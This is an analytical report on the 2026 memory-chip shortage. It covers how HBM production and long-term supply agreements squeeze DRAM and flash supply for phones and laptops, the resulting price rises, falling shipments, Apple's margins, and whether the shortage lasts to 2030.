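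An HBM die holds fewer bits than an ordinary DRAM die of the same size because the vertical connections and the wide interface take up room. Stacking also wastes good dies. If each layer has a 99% chance of bonding properly, only 89% of 12-layer stacks work, and the maker loses the good dies in the rest.

Suppose a memory maker processes N wafers, uses a share h of them for HBM, and needs r times as much wafer area for each bit of HBM. Counting output in wafers' worth of ordinary DRAM,

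ordinary DRAM = N × (1 − h)

HBM = N × h ÷ r

The table applies this to 100 wafers and a ratio of 3. The shares are illustrative, and the last column assumes that servers always take 40 units of the ordinary DRAM.

| Wafers used for HBM | HBM made | Ordinary DRAM made | Left for phones, laptops and other devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | 80 | 40 |
| 25 | 8.3 | 75 | 35 |
| 30 | 10 | 70 | 30 |

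Moving ten wafers to HBM cuts ordinary DRAM by an eighth, but device makers lose a quarter of their supply because servers still get the same amount. Building more capacity may not make up the loss. If the maker processed 110 wafers and used 30% of them for HBM, it would still make only 77 units of ordinary DRAM, fewer than the 80 it started with. A higher ratio would make the shortage worse. At 4 to 1, the ten units of HBM in the last row would take 40 wafers instead of 30.

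A Rubin accelerator with 288 gigabytes of HBM takes up as much wafer capacity as about 864 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. That would be enough for about 100 phones with 8.5 gigabytes each, the average TrendForce expects for 2026, according to *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026).

The ratio also raises the cost of making memory. Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that Micron named it as one reason for its higher DRAM cost per bit. But Micron forecast a gross margin of about 86% for the following quarter, so scarcity explains far more of what its customers pay than production costs do.

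### Servers now pay more than HBM does

HBM is only part of the competition. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (October 2025) predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E during 2026. Current prices suggest that ordinary DRAM now earns more per wafer.

TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3–5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24–44 per gigabyte (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Bernstein's forecast is higher, at $53 per gigabyte. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, which holds two gigabytes, sold for $60.33 on the open market on 27 November. At that price, about $30 per gigabyte, the wafer area that yields one gigabyte of HBM could yield about three gigabytes of DDR5, worth about $90. That is two to four times TrendForce's forecast price for the HBM.

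Large customers probably pay less than the open-market price, which reduces the gap, but HBM4 would earn more per wafer than DDR5 only if DDR5 sold for less than about $8–15 per gigabyte, even ignoring the cost of stacking. SK hynix appears to be in the same position. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that the company told analysts in October that higher HBM4 prices would considerably narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM next year. Makers probably keep supplying HBM because they have already agreed volumes and want to retain Nvidia as a customer after ordinary DRAM gets cheaper.

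Phone and laptop makers are therefore competing with servers for ordinary DRAM too. SK hynix shipped over 40% more server DDR5 in the third quarter than in the second, while its total DRAM shipments, measured in bits, grew by only about 10%. If server DDR5 made up more than a quarter of its second-quarter shipments, shipments of all its other DRAM must have fallen.

AI servers also compete directly with phones for the same type of memory, low-power DRAM. Nvidia's Vera CPUs use it, and memory makers now sell it for servers in modules called SOCAMM. If Nvidia halved the amount in each rack, as TrendForce reported it might, phone makers would face somewhat less competition for it.

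Cloud companies are willing to spend heavily on memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash would make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure looks too high. TrendForce expected total capital spending to grow by 50%, which would leave about 9% less than in 2026 for everything else, including buildings, power equipment and processors. In November, TrendForce lowered its forecasts for memory sales in 2027, though it still expected DRAM sales to grow by 69%.

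Prices have risen this much even though the measured shortage is fairly small. DRAMeXchange's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026), from TrendForce's price-tracking service, put DRAM supply only 1–2% below demand in 2026. A phone can't work without DRAM, so its maker will pay much more before cancelling an order, and prices have to rise a long way before demand falls to match supply. The estimate probably leaves out some of the demand that high prices have already removed, such as demand for memory in cheap phones that manufacturers decided not to build.

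When asked about HBM, SK hynix said customers want more than twice what it can supply. That suggests a much larger shortage, but it may not apply to other types of memory, and customers may be asking for more than they need, as they do with CoWoS.

### Flash follows a different path

A gigabyte of flash takes about the same wafer area in a data centre drive as in a laptop, so there is no equivalent of HBM's three-to-one penalty. Many data centre drives use less area per gigabyte because their QLC flash stores four bits in each cell instead of the usual three.

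Flash came under pressure because data centres ordered so much of it so quickly. In late 2025, a shortage of hard disks led cloud companies to switch quickly to QLC flash drives, according to I-Connect007's *NAND Flash Prices to Rise 5–10% in 4Q25*. By October 2026, TrendForce expected data centres' demand for flash to grow by more than 80% over the year, 蘇 (2026) reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*.

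Suppose data centres took 30 of every 100 units of flash made in 2025. If the amount they took grew by 80% in 2026 while total output grew by 15%, they would take 54 of 115 units. Other buyers, including phone and laptop makers, would get 61 units instead of 70, a 13% drop despite the higher output.

DRAM production also limited the supply of flash. When DRAM became more profitable, companies that make both converted some flash lines to DRAM, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). HBM can therefore make laptop storage more expensive even though it uses no flash, because it takes up DRAM wafers and so raises DRAM prices.

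Flash is now much easier to get than DRAM. TrendForce expects the supply of flash, in bits, to grow by 25–30% in 2027, while SK hynix expects demand to grow by a high-teens percentage. If supply and demand started in balance, that would leave a surplus of roughly 6–10%, though some of the extra output will first have to make up for this year's shortage.

Device makers are also buying less flash by fitting smaller drives in laptops. In the fourth quarter, laptop and phone makers used up their stocks and bought little, so memory makers had to be more flexible on price. Among flash products, TrendForce expected price rises to accelerate only for data centre drives.

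### Contract prices since late 2025

Memory makers sell most of their chips at contract prices, which they negotiate with large customers such as Apple or Dell, often every quarter. Traders and smaller buyers pay spot prices for chips available immediately. The spot market is much smaller, but its prices react faster.

The table shows how much contract prices rose from one quarter to the next. The figures are TrendForce's latest forecasts for each quarter, except the one for ordinary DRAM in the second quarter of 2026.

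| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM | Phone DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 18–23% | – | 5–10% |
| Q1 2026 | 90–95% | about 90% | 55–60% |
| Q2 2026 | about 80% | 70–83% | – |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | 8–13% | 10–15% |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | less than in Q3 | 8–13% |

DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) gives the third-quarter forecasts for ordinary DRAM and flash, and TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* gives the one for phone DRAM. PC DRAM prices rose faster than phone DRAM prices at first, and TrendForce expected them to at least double in the first quarter of 2026. For later quarters, the best guide to PC memory prices is the figures for ordinary DRAM, which include PC memory.

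Multiplied together, the increases put ordinary DRAM at about 5–6 times its price in the third quarter of 2025. Phone DRAM cost about 3.5–3.9 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as at the end of 2025. Flash prices roughly doubled, even without counting the second quarter of 2026.

The true rise in DRAM prices may be larger. TrendForce raised its forecast for the first quarter from 55–60% to 90–95%. The 80% figure for the second quarter comes from Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), which relayed a TrendForce summary of press reports. The same summary gives increases of about 40% for the third quarter and 20% for the fourth. Including those would make ordinary DRAM about seven times as expensive as in the third quarter of 2025.

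SK hynix's results show what customers actually paid. Its average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high 20s in the third quarter, between TrendForce's 13–18% and the press reports' 40%. That average includes HBM4, which costs more than earlier HBM, so the price of ordinary DRAM probably rose by less. Its average flash price rose by around 25%, well above the forecast of 10–15%, partly because the company sold more of the expensive data centre drives.

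Contract prices for DRAM are still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce expects increases of 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two. A company renewing its contracts every quarter would still pay 8–31% more by the end of 2027 than it does now.

After rising, spot prices for flash recently fell by more than 20% as distributors tried to clear their stocks, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026). TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the price of a 512-gigabit flash chip fell by as much as 32% in a quarter, to $14.30. By 23 November it had fallen to $13.79, or about 22 cents per gigabyte.

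Flash contract prices should follow soon. TrendForce cut its forecast for the fourth quarter from a rise of 15–20% to 8–13%, and expects a fall of 0–5% in the first quarter of 2027. In July it had expected the shortage to ease only in the second half of 2027. Han (2026) reported in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* that flash suppliers saw no room for further increases after about 18 months of gains.

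The evidence that DRAM prices have started to fall is much weaker. On 27 November, the spot price of the DDR5 chip fell by 0.7% and that of an older DDR4 chip by 1%, which could easily be noise. DDR4 costs about $43 per gigabyte, over 40% more than the newer DDR5, because the largest makers are phasing it out, so switching to older memory is not a cheap option for device makers.

### What long-term agreements leave for device makers

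A long-term agreement commits a memory maker to supply a customer for several years. SK hynix has signed such agreements with 14 customers, including the main cloud companies. They usually last five years, and customers pay deposits so that they can't easily cancel their orders.

The agreements also set a minimum and maximum price. Suppose these are $10 and $14 per gigabyte. If the market price rises to $20, the customer still pays $14, and if it falls to $8, the customer pays $10. The upper limits already seem to be holding some prices down. TrendForce reported in October that prices for server DRAM sold under these agreements were rising more slowly than the market average.

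These agreements cover more than half of SK hynix's output for 2027 and 2028. The company describes its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" to the end of 2029, but that includes orders it is still negotiating, so a phone maker could win some of that memory by offering more.

The agreements make shortages worse for customers who don't have one. If a maker has promised 55 of every 100 units and produces only 95, the other customers get 40 units instead of 45. A 5% shortfall in output becomes an 11% shortfall for them, so the prices they pay have to rise further to bring demand into line with supply. In a glut, these customers would see the largest price cuts.

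Phone makers have their own long-term agreements, and in the third quarter they held an average of 12–14 weeks of DRAM. TrendForce reported that most American phone brands settled their contracts for early 2026 before Chinese brands did. PC makers should receive the volumes they agreed for 2026, but TrendForce warned that their supply could shrink in 2027 as factories switch to server memory, so they kept buying in the fourth quarter even though expensive memory was hurting laptop sales.

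The shortage hits smaller buyers hardest. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said DRAM supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. That figure more likely describes what is left for companies that buy chips to build memory modules (the sticks of RAM in desktops and some laptops). It can't describe total output, because SK hynix alone expected to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third.

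One of these companies, Taiwan's Team Group, expects the shortage to be at its worst until mid-2027, with prices of some products rising by 30–40% a quarter (Lilly, 2026, *Apple And Team Group Reveal When The Memory Crisis Will Hit*). That is far above TrendForce's forecast of 5–10% for early 2027. Team Group profits when customers rush to buy. But it also depends on the part of the market that long-term agreements squeeze hardest, so both forecasts could be right for different buyers.

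### More packaging could mean less phone memory

If TSMC packages more accelerators, memory makers have to supply more HBM. KeyBanc forecasts 190,000 extra CoWoS wafers for Nvidia in 2027. If each held 12 Rubin packages, they would need about 660 million gigabytes of HBM, including the memory lost in failed packages. At three times the wafer capacity per gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, making that HBM would use the capacity for nearly 2 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for about 230 million phones.

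Phone production wouldn't fall by that much, because memory makers are also expanding. SK hynix expects the DRAM market, measured in bits, to grow by around 25% in 2027. But much of the new output would go to accelerators, so solving the packaging shortage could prolong the memory shortage for phones.

A new CoWoS line would reduce the memory supply for phones only if Nvidia could get enough HBM to use it. SK hynix has already agreed next year's HBM volumes and prices with its main customers, so the line couldn't quickly get more from it. Without extra HBM from elsewhere, the line would stand partly idle and phone makers would lose no memory supply.

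Nvidia may have found a way around this limit. Media reports in October claimed that it was moving from 12-layer HBM stacks to a mix that includes 8-layer ones, accepting lower bandwidth to ease pressure on its supply chain. When analysts asked about this, SK hynix didn't name the customer, but confirmed that when HBM is scarce, customers use shorter stacks to build more accelerators from the same amount of memory.

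A 12-layer stack in a Rubin chip holds 36 gigabytes, or three gigabytes per layer. An eight-layer stack would hold 24 gigabytes, reducing the whole chip's memory from 288 gigabytes to 192. The same number of memory dies could then supply 50% more accelerators. If the next version, HBM4E, held four gigabytes per layer, an eight-layer stack would hold 32 gigabytes, recovering most of the lost capacity.

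Shorter HBM stacks would help phone makers only if packaging is scarcer than HBM. If packaging limits Nvidia to a million Rubin chips, cutting the HBM on each by 96 gigabytes would free enough wafer capacity to make the memory for about 34 million phones. If HBM is the limit, Nvidia would spread the same amount of it across more accelerators, and phone makers would gain nothing. They could lose, because more accelerators need more CPUs, and those CPUs use the same type of DRAM as phones.

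The second outcome is more likely. Nvidia would have little reason to accept less memory per chip if it had plenty of HBM and too little packaging, and SK hynix says the change hasn't altered its outlook for HBM demand. Shorter stacks would also increase demand for CoWoS, since every extra accelerator needs its own package, and that would strengthen TSMC's case for charging more.

A higher CoWoS price could in theory help phone makers by reducing demand for accelerators, but the effect would be tiny. Suppose Nvidia passed on the whole rise, adding 0.6% to the price of an accelerator, and its customers bought 0.6% fewer. If HBM took a quarter of all DRAM wafers, this would free 0.15% of them and increase the supply of ordinary DRAM by 0.2%. Even that increase wouldn't happen as long as packaging limits Nvidia's output.

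A large shortage of accelerators can reduce demand for memory, as happened in China. Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for data centre drives partly because they couldn't get enough GPUs, though they also had large stocks and were earning less from AI than they had hoped. The cuts exceeded the extra orders from North America and are a main reason flash is getting cheaper.

DRAM buyers didn't get the same relief. Some Chinese cloud companies also cut orders for server DRAM that their long-term agreements didn't cover, but North American cloud companies took much of it, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). A shortage of accelerators would help phone makers only if it were so widespread that no other cloud company wanted the memory.

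## What dearer chips and memory do to phone and laptop prices

Phones and laptops became more expensive in 2026, mainly because memory prices rose. Higher DRAM and flash prices added roughly $75–102 to the cost of the parts in a typical mid-range phone over the year. The wafer price rise reported for 2027 would add $1–4. A higher CoWoS price would add nothing, because the phone contains no CoWoS package.

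### Business Standard's argument

The article that Business Standard published on 28 October makes a chain of claims, some much better supported than others.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| AI data centres are taking up memory and chipmaking capacity | Established: TSMC and the memory makers both describe it |
| Phones and laptops already cost more as a result | Established for memory: Apple blamed memory for its own price rises |
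| CoWoS may cost up to 20% more | Unconfirmed, and mainly about AI processors |
| Wafers may cost 5–10% more in 2027 | Unconfirmed by TSMC, but Taiwanese chip designers have received notices of higher prices |
| Phones and laptops could become more expensive still | Likely because of memory, slightly because of wafers, hardly at all because of CoWoS |

The article ties the packaging price rise mainly to AI processors, but its opening sentence suggests that the rise could add to the cost pressures on "the electronics industry". That industry includes Nvidia as well as phone makers, so the sentence could be true even if no phone costs more. The CoWoS price rise would affect a phone's price only if the phone used CoWoS or if the indirect effect were large enough to notice.

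Other outlets reached the same conclusion without mentioning packaging. NDTV's *Smartphones, Laptops To Get More Expensive As AI's Latest Victims* did so in June, four months before the CoWoS report, citing only memory. Outlook Business' *Chipflation explained* reported Morgan Stanley's view that AI companies have created a two-tier market in which data centres get memory before consumer devices do. On the same day as Business Standard's article, AppleInsider's *The global memory crisis will annoy everyone until 2030 at least* (2026) warned of higher prices and a further shortage. The site 9to5Mac also wrote about Apple's memory costs that day, and ASCII.jp's *アップルに値上げ圧力 メモリ不足は2030年まで続く？* (2026) relayed its story to Japanese readers.

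### One phone and one laptop

Detailed breakdowns of part costs are rare, but Business Today's *How AI is rewriting the rules of the chip industry* (2026) gives memory's share. Memory used to make up 10–15% of a phone's bill of materials (the total cost of its parts), but its share passed 20% in 2025. In laptops, DRAM and solid-state drives together made up as much as a quarter of the cost by January 2026.

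The table applies those shares to a phone with 8 gigabytes of DRAM and a laptop with 16, whose parts cost $200 and $500 respectively at the end of 2025. It treats a fifth of each device's parts cost as memory and storage. The split between the parts is illustrative.

| Part | Price change | Phone, end of 2025 | Added to phone | Laptop, end of 2025 | Added to laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | 3.5–4.4 times as much (phone), 4.3–4.8 times (laptop) | $25 | $62–86 | $60 | $195–226 |
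| Flash storage | 1.8–2.1 times as much | $15 | $13–16 | $40 | $34–43 |
| Processor | wafers up 5–10% | $40 | $1–4 | $120 | $3–12 |
| CoWoS | up 10–20% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Everything else | none | $120 | $0 | $280 | $0 |

The memory figures compound TrendForce's contract price rises for the four quarters of 2026. The flash figure leaves out the second quarter, for which there is no figure, and the phone DRAM figure allows for a rise of 0% to 13% in the fourth. The lower processor figure assumes that wafers make up half of what the device maker pays and that the chip supplier passes on exactly its added cost. The higher figure assumes that the supplier keeps a 50% gross margin. The laptop's processor would avoid the rise if Intel made it in its own factories.

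Higher memory and storage prices add at least 18 times as much to the cost of each device as the rise in wafer prices does. Memory and storage would now make up more than 40% of each device's parts cost. The laptop's DRAM would cost $16–18 per gigabyte, far below the $30 or so that traders paid for DDR5 in late November, so the estimate isn't excessive. But some makers will have paid less, because they had stocks or agreements that capped the price.

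This comparison partly overstates memory's effect on future prices, because most of the memory rise has already happened and the wafer rise is still to come. TrendForce's forecasts imply that DRAM prices will rise 8–31% during 2027. That would add $7–34 to the phone and $20–89 to the laptop, while cheaper flash might take a dollar or two off the phone and about $4 off the laptop. Memory would still add more than wafers, but less than twice as much for the phone at the low end of the forecasts. If DRAM prices stopped rising, wafers would add more than memory.

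Processor prices could also rise by more than the cost of wafers. In July, *Not just RAM, even chip running inside phones to become costlier* (Sriram, 2026) reported that phone chip suppliers, including Qualcomm, were planning to raise prices over the next few quarters. Even so, the price of the $40 processor would have to almost triple to add as much to the phone's cost as memory did.

### What makers did about it

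PC makers responded early to higher memory costs. Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, told investors about these costs on 25 November 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Memory loss* (2025). HP's chief executive, Enrique Lores, said the same month that HP would raise PC prices. A news story carried by LexisNexis, citing TrendForce, reported that Dell and Lenovo planned increases of up to 20% for early 2026. That figure is the top of a reported plan, so it doesn't show what buyers paid. If the laptop in the table sold for $750, a 20% rise would bring in $150, well below the $230–270 that memory and storage added over the year.

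Phone makers soon followed, especially in India, where many buyers choose cheap models. In December 2025, the business magazine Entrepreneur quoted an analyst as saying that many makers had raised the prices of budget phones and laptops by 10–15%. Kawoosa's *Is the ‘Memory Famine’ Set to Shock Your Wallet* cites the Indian research firm Techarc's figure of an average 15% rise across price tiers in the seven months after November 2025. At that rate, a phone that cost 20,000 rupees would cost 23,000.

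Kawoosa also expected few good deals in the autumn festival season, when Indian shops usually cut prices. Losing a discount raises what buyers pay even if the list price stays the same. If a shop used to take 10% off a 20,000-rupee phone for Diwali, and this year sold it at a new list price of 23,000, the buyer would pay 28% more than last year's 18,000.

Xiaomi sells about 15% of India's smartphones. Its president, Lu Weibing, predicted in November 2025 that higher prices would shrink the market, according to Outlook Business' *'AI Tax' to Further Squeeze India’s Price-Sensitive Smartphone Buyers*. The company told the magazine it would take "measured steps" to limit the effect on customers.

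Apple held off raising prices until June 2026. Cook, then its chief executive, warned that iPhones, Macs and iPads would all cost more, and Liu (2026), in *Memory shortage drives long-term uptrend as Apple hikes prices*, was writing about the increases by 29 June. On 30 July, Cook told analysts that Apple had "reluctantly raised prices" on the iPad and Mac because of "exponential increases in memory prices" (Earnings Call Intelligence (2026), in *AAPL Q3'26 Conference Call Notes*). He compared the memory market to a "100-year flood" (Oreskovic (2026), in *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*). These remarks are the clearest evidence for the link between memory and device prices, because companies rarely volunteer that they have raised prices and Apple also named the cause.

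By the end of June, Microsoft and Nintendo had also signalled price rises for games consoles, according to Liang (2026) in *Lenovo warns elevated memory prices could become the new norm beyond 2030*.

Some makers kept the price the same and put in less memory. Reducing the DRAM in the table's phone from 8 gigabytes to 6 would save $22–28, several times what the wafer price rise would add. The buyer pays the same for a phone that can keep fewer apps open and may feel slow sooner, which is a hidden price increase that average selling prices don't reflect.

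In November, Counterpoint found that phone makers had raised prices, cut memory, withdrawn low-margin phones and focused on fewer products and markets (Prokerala's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026)). Several contract phone manufacturers had reduced capacity because the big Android brands cut their orders.

### Apple's results

Apple's accounts show how a rich company divides the higher cost of chips and memory between its customers and itself. Apple (2026) reported revenue of $114.5 billion for the quarter to 26 September, up 12% from a year earlier, and a gross margin of 47.9%. Its new chief executive, John Ternus, told analysts on 2 November, "For the December quarter, we expect even higher memory costs." Apple expects its memory costs to keep rising after that. Ternus called the increases "unprecedented", according to a Reuters report quoted by Tsai (2026)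 in *Apple's Q4 2026 Results*.

US tariff refunds inflate Apple's margins. Herrera (2026) reported in *Apple outpaces sales expectations as it continues to battle surging memory chip* that the refunds added about two percentage points in the June quarter and one in the September quarter.

| Quarter | Reported gross margin | Without refunds |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| June 2026 | 50.1% | about 48.1% |
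| September 2026 | 47.9% | about 46.9% |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 45–46% | 45–46% |

Smaller refunds caused about one point of the 2.2-point fall in margin between June and September. The rest of the fall was small compared with the rise in memory prices, and the September margin without refunds was only 0.3 points lower than a year earlier. Higher prices, a more profitable mix of products and growing sales of services such as iCloud must have covered most of the extra cost.

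In *He admit it!*, Snell (2026) concludes that Apple has both raised prices and given up margin, which fits the figures. But he goes too far in attributing all of the next fall in margin to memory, since he also quotes Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, explaining that the cloud costs of the new Siri AI will affect it too. Snell also treats a $33 billion increase in Apple's purchase commitments as a sign of higher part prices. Some of the increase probably does reflect higher prices, but Apple could also be ordering more parts, or ordering them further ahead, to protect itself from the shortage.

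Shortages may have made it easier for Apple to charge more, because a company that can't meet demand loses few sales when it raises prices. Apple's operations chief, Sabih Khan, said that Macs and iPads would probably be in short supply throughout the holiday quarter.

### Why cheap phones are hit hardest

A cheap phone uses less memory than an expensive one, but memory makes up a larger share of its price. The next table uses the memory prices from the phone example above and illustrative selling prices.

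| Phone | Price | DRAM and storage | Added cost | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $150 | 4 GB, 128 GB | $37–51 | 25–34% |
| Mid-range | $350 | 8 GB, 256 GB | $75–102 | 21–29% |
| Premium | $1,000 | 12 GB, 512 GB | $119–161 | 12–16% |

Counterpoint found the same pattern at an earlier stage. By December 2025, higher DRAM prices had raised the parts cost of low-end phones by about 25%, mid-range phones by 15% and high-end phones by 10%. The firm expected a further rise of 10–15% by mid-2026.

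Profit margins widen the difference. If the maker of the $150 phone earned a gross margin of 10%, or $15, the added cost would be more than twice its profit, so it would have to raise the price or stop making the phone. If the maker of the $1,000 phone earned a gross margin of 40%, or $400, it could absorb the whole $161 and still make money.

A maker that can't get enough memory has another reason to abandon cheap phones. Twelve gigabytes of DRAM is enough for three cheap phones or one premium phone. Before the price rise, the three cheap phones earned $45 in total, and the premium phone earned $400. The maker would choose the premium phone even if memory prices hadn't risen, as long as it could find a buyer. That explains why brands have withdrawn cheap models instead of charging more for them.

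Apple has the most room to delay price rises. Wholesalers and phone networks paid it an average of $927 per iPhone in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *Apple Q1 2026* (2026). Apple probably has much less room with its cheapest new laptop, the $599 MacBook Neo, because memory makes up a larger share of the price.

Long-term agreements with memory makers also delay the effect of higher memory prices, though less than they might seem to. ASCII.jp relays 9to5Mac's guess that Apple is one of the 14 customers with such agreements at SK hynix, and that Apple had to accept large price rises to secure its supply. Neither Apple nor SK hynix has published the terms. Ternus's forecast that memory costs will keep rising suggests that Apple's contracts do more to secure its supply than to limit its costs.

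Inventories delay the effect for everyone. A phone maker with about three months of DRAM in stock may build a phone in December with memory bought at September's price. Shoppers could therefore face further price increases for some months after contract prices level off.

### Fewer phones at a higher average price

Phone shipments fell by 22% in the third quarter of 2026, to 255.3 million, the largest drop on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). On 2 December, IDC forecast a 14% fall for all of 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, which would be the worst year since 2012. IDC expects phone makers to raise prices by 10–30% and the average price to reach $682 in 2027, according to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). IDC also expects PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage that year.

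In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast that the average smartphone price would rise by 27.6% to $581 in 2026, which implies an average of about $455 in 2025. The other figures below follow from the December forecast.

| Year | Phones shipped | Average price | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,268 million | $455 | $577 billion |
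| 2026 | 1,090 million | $585 | $638 billion |
| 2027 | 953 million | $682 | $650 billion |

Buyers would spend about 13% more in 2027 than in 2025 and get a quarter fewer phones.

GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average phone price rises when cheap phones disappear, even if no remaining phone changes price. IDC counted 533 million phones under $200 in 2025, about 42% of the market, and now expects 180 million in 2027, or 19%. An average price of $682 therefore doesn't mean that the same phone will cost 50% more than it did in 2025.

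The size of this effect depends on what those phones cost. If they averaged $130 in 2025, all other phones averaged about $690. Applying the 2027 mix to those unchanged prices gives an overall average of about $585. The disappearance of cheap phones would then account for $130 of the $227 increase, or 57%, and higher prices would account for the rest. The true effect of higher prices is larger, because a phone that goes from $190 to $220 leaves the cheap group but is still on sale. Whether a cheap phone is discontinued or becomes more expensive, the people who used to buy it have to pay more, buy second-hand or keep their old phone.

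Counterpoint agrees with IDC about 2026, forecasting a 13.9% fall in shipments, but expects only a further 6% fall in 2027. That would leave shipments 19% below their 2025 level, compared with 25% in IDC's forecast. Neither firm's record justifies much confidence in the exact figure. A year ago, Counterpoint expected shipments to fall by just 2.1% in 2026 and the average price to rise by 6.9%. IDC was too pessimistic in August, when it forecast a 16.7% fall for 2026, though it has since become more pessimistic about cheap phones in 2027.

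### Tariffs, currencies and newer products

Tariffs can also make phones and laptops more expensive. A tariff charged as a percentage of a product's import value adds to any rise in the cost of parts. If the $230–270 of extra memory cost in the laptop raised its import value by the same amount, a 10% tariff would add another $23–27, about twice the largest estimate for the wafer rise. Smaller tariff refunds also caused about half of the fall in Apple's gross margin between the June and September quarters.

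Exchange rates matter most outside the United States, since memory makers generally price their chips in dollars. After this year's increases, the parts in the mid-range phone cost about $275–300. A 5% rise in the dollar against the rupee would add $14–15, at the old exchange rate, to an Indian buyer's cost for those parts, which is also more than the wafer rise would add. But the dollar would have to gain 37–51% to raise the cost of the original $200 of parts as much as memory has.

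The fall in sales was widespread, which also points to a shared cause. In China, smartphone shipments fell 15.4% to 57.9 million in the third quarter as higher component costs pushed up prices, according to IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026). Combined with IDC's global figure, that implies a fall of about 24% in the rest of the world. A local tax or a weak currency could explain a drop in one country but not in nearly all of them. Huawei's shipments in China grew 17.3% in the same quarter, though, so expensive memory doesn't hurt every brand equally.

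New products raise average prices too. Apple launched its first folding phone, the iPhone Duo, in September, and its newest processors use TSMC's more expensive 2-nanometre process. Buyers of these products pay more partly because they get more, so Apple's revenue growth is a poor measure of how much it has raised prices for the same device.

The effect on household budgets as a whole is small. Axios' *Why "chipflation" is here to stay* (2026) notes that other products carry more weight in the US government's measure of consumer prices. If phones and computers made up 1% of a household's spending, a 20% rise in their prices would add 0.2 percentage points to its inflation rate.

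## Whether the memory shortage will last through 2030

DRAM will probably stay scarce through 2027, and forecasters disagree about 2028. SK hynix predicts a shortage through 2030, which is possible, but the company has published contracted volumes only for 2027 and 2028. Its forecast also doesn't apply well to flash, which is already getting easier to buy.

### What SK hynix told investors

In a press release on 28 October 2026, SK hynix projected that the memory shortage would persist through 2030, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026) gives the company's reasons as the "technical difficulty of leading-edge processes" and the long time it takes to build factories. SK hynix also reported record results that day, with third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion),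 more than four times the figure a year earlier, and an operating margin of 80%.

Memory makers have traditionally increased output by shrinking the memory cells on each die, but SK hynix told analysts that finer processes now add fewer bits. HBM also takes up more wafer area, so building more factories won't necessarily increase supply. On the demand side, 董 reports that SK hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, cited outside forecasts that cloud companies' capital spending would grow by more than 60% in 2027 and that the market for AI data centre infrastructure would grow by about 40% a year to 2030.

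SK hynix's order book is the best evidence for the forecast, though some parts are firmer than others. Long-term agreements with 14 customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, but the claim that DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" to the end of 2029 also counts orders still under negotiation. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판* (박, 2026) reports that the company plans to keep about the same share under contract in later years and use the rest flexibly, so much of the 2029 output may depend on customers' plans. The claim that customers want more than twice as much HBM as SK hynix can supply is the least firm, because customers don't have to buy everything they ask for.

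The sold-out claim doesn't cover flash, although the previous year's did. The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025) reported that HBM, other DRAM and flash were all virtually sold out through 2026. Four weeks after the 2026 results, TrendForce forecast that flash would return to oversupply in 2027, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026).

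Flash makers are also expanding. In *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*, 권 (2026) reported that TrendForce expects them to raise capital spending by 26.7% in 2027, to $29.9 billion. TrendForce still expects flash revenue to grow by 29%. With 25–30% more flash on sale, that implies an average price close to the 2026 average, which is below the late-2026 price because flash was much cheaper at the start of that year.

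Apple-focused outlets presented the forecast as a warning from an Apple supplier, SK hynix. The 9to5Mac story relayed by ASCII.jp discusses SK hynix's 14 agreements, and AppleInsider published its own 2030 warning on the day of the results. AppleInsider also changed "through 2030" to "until 2030 at least" in its headline. The forecast covers the whole memory market and gives no separate outlook for Apple.

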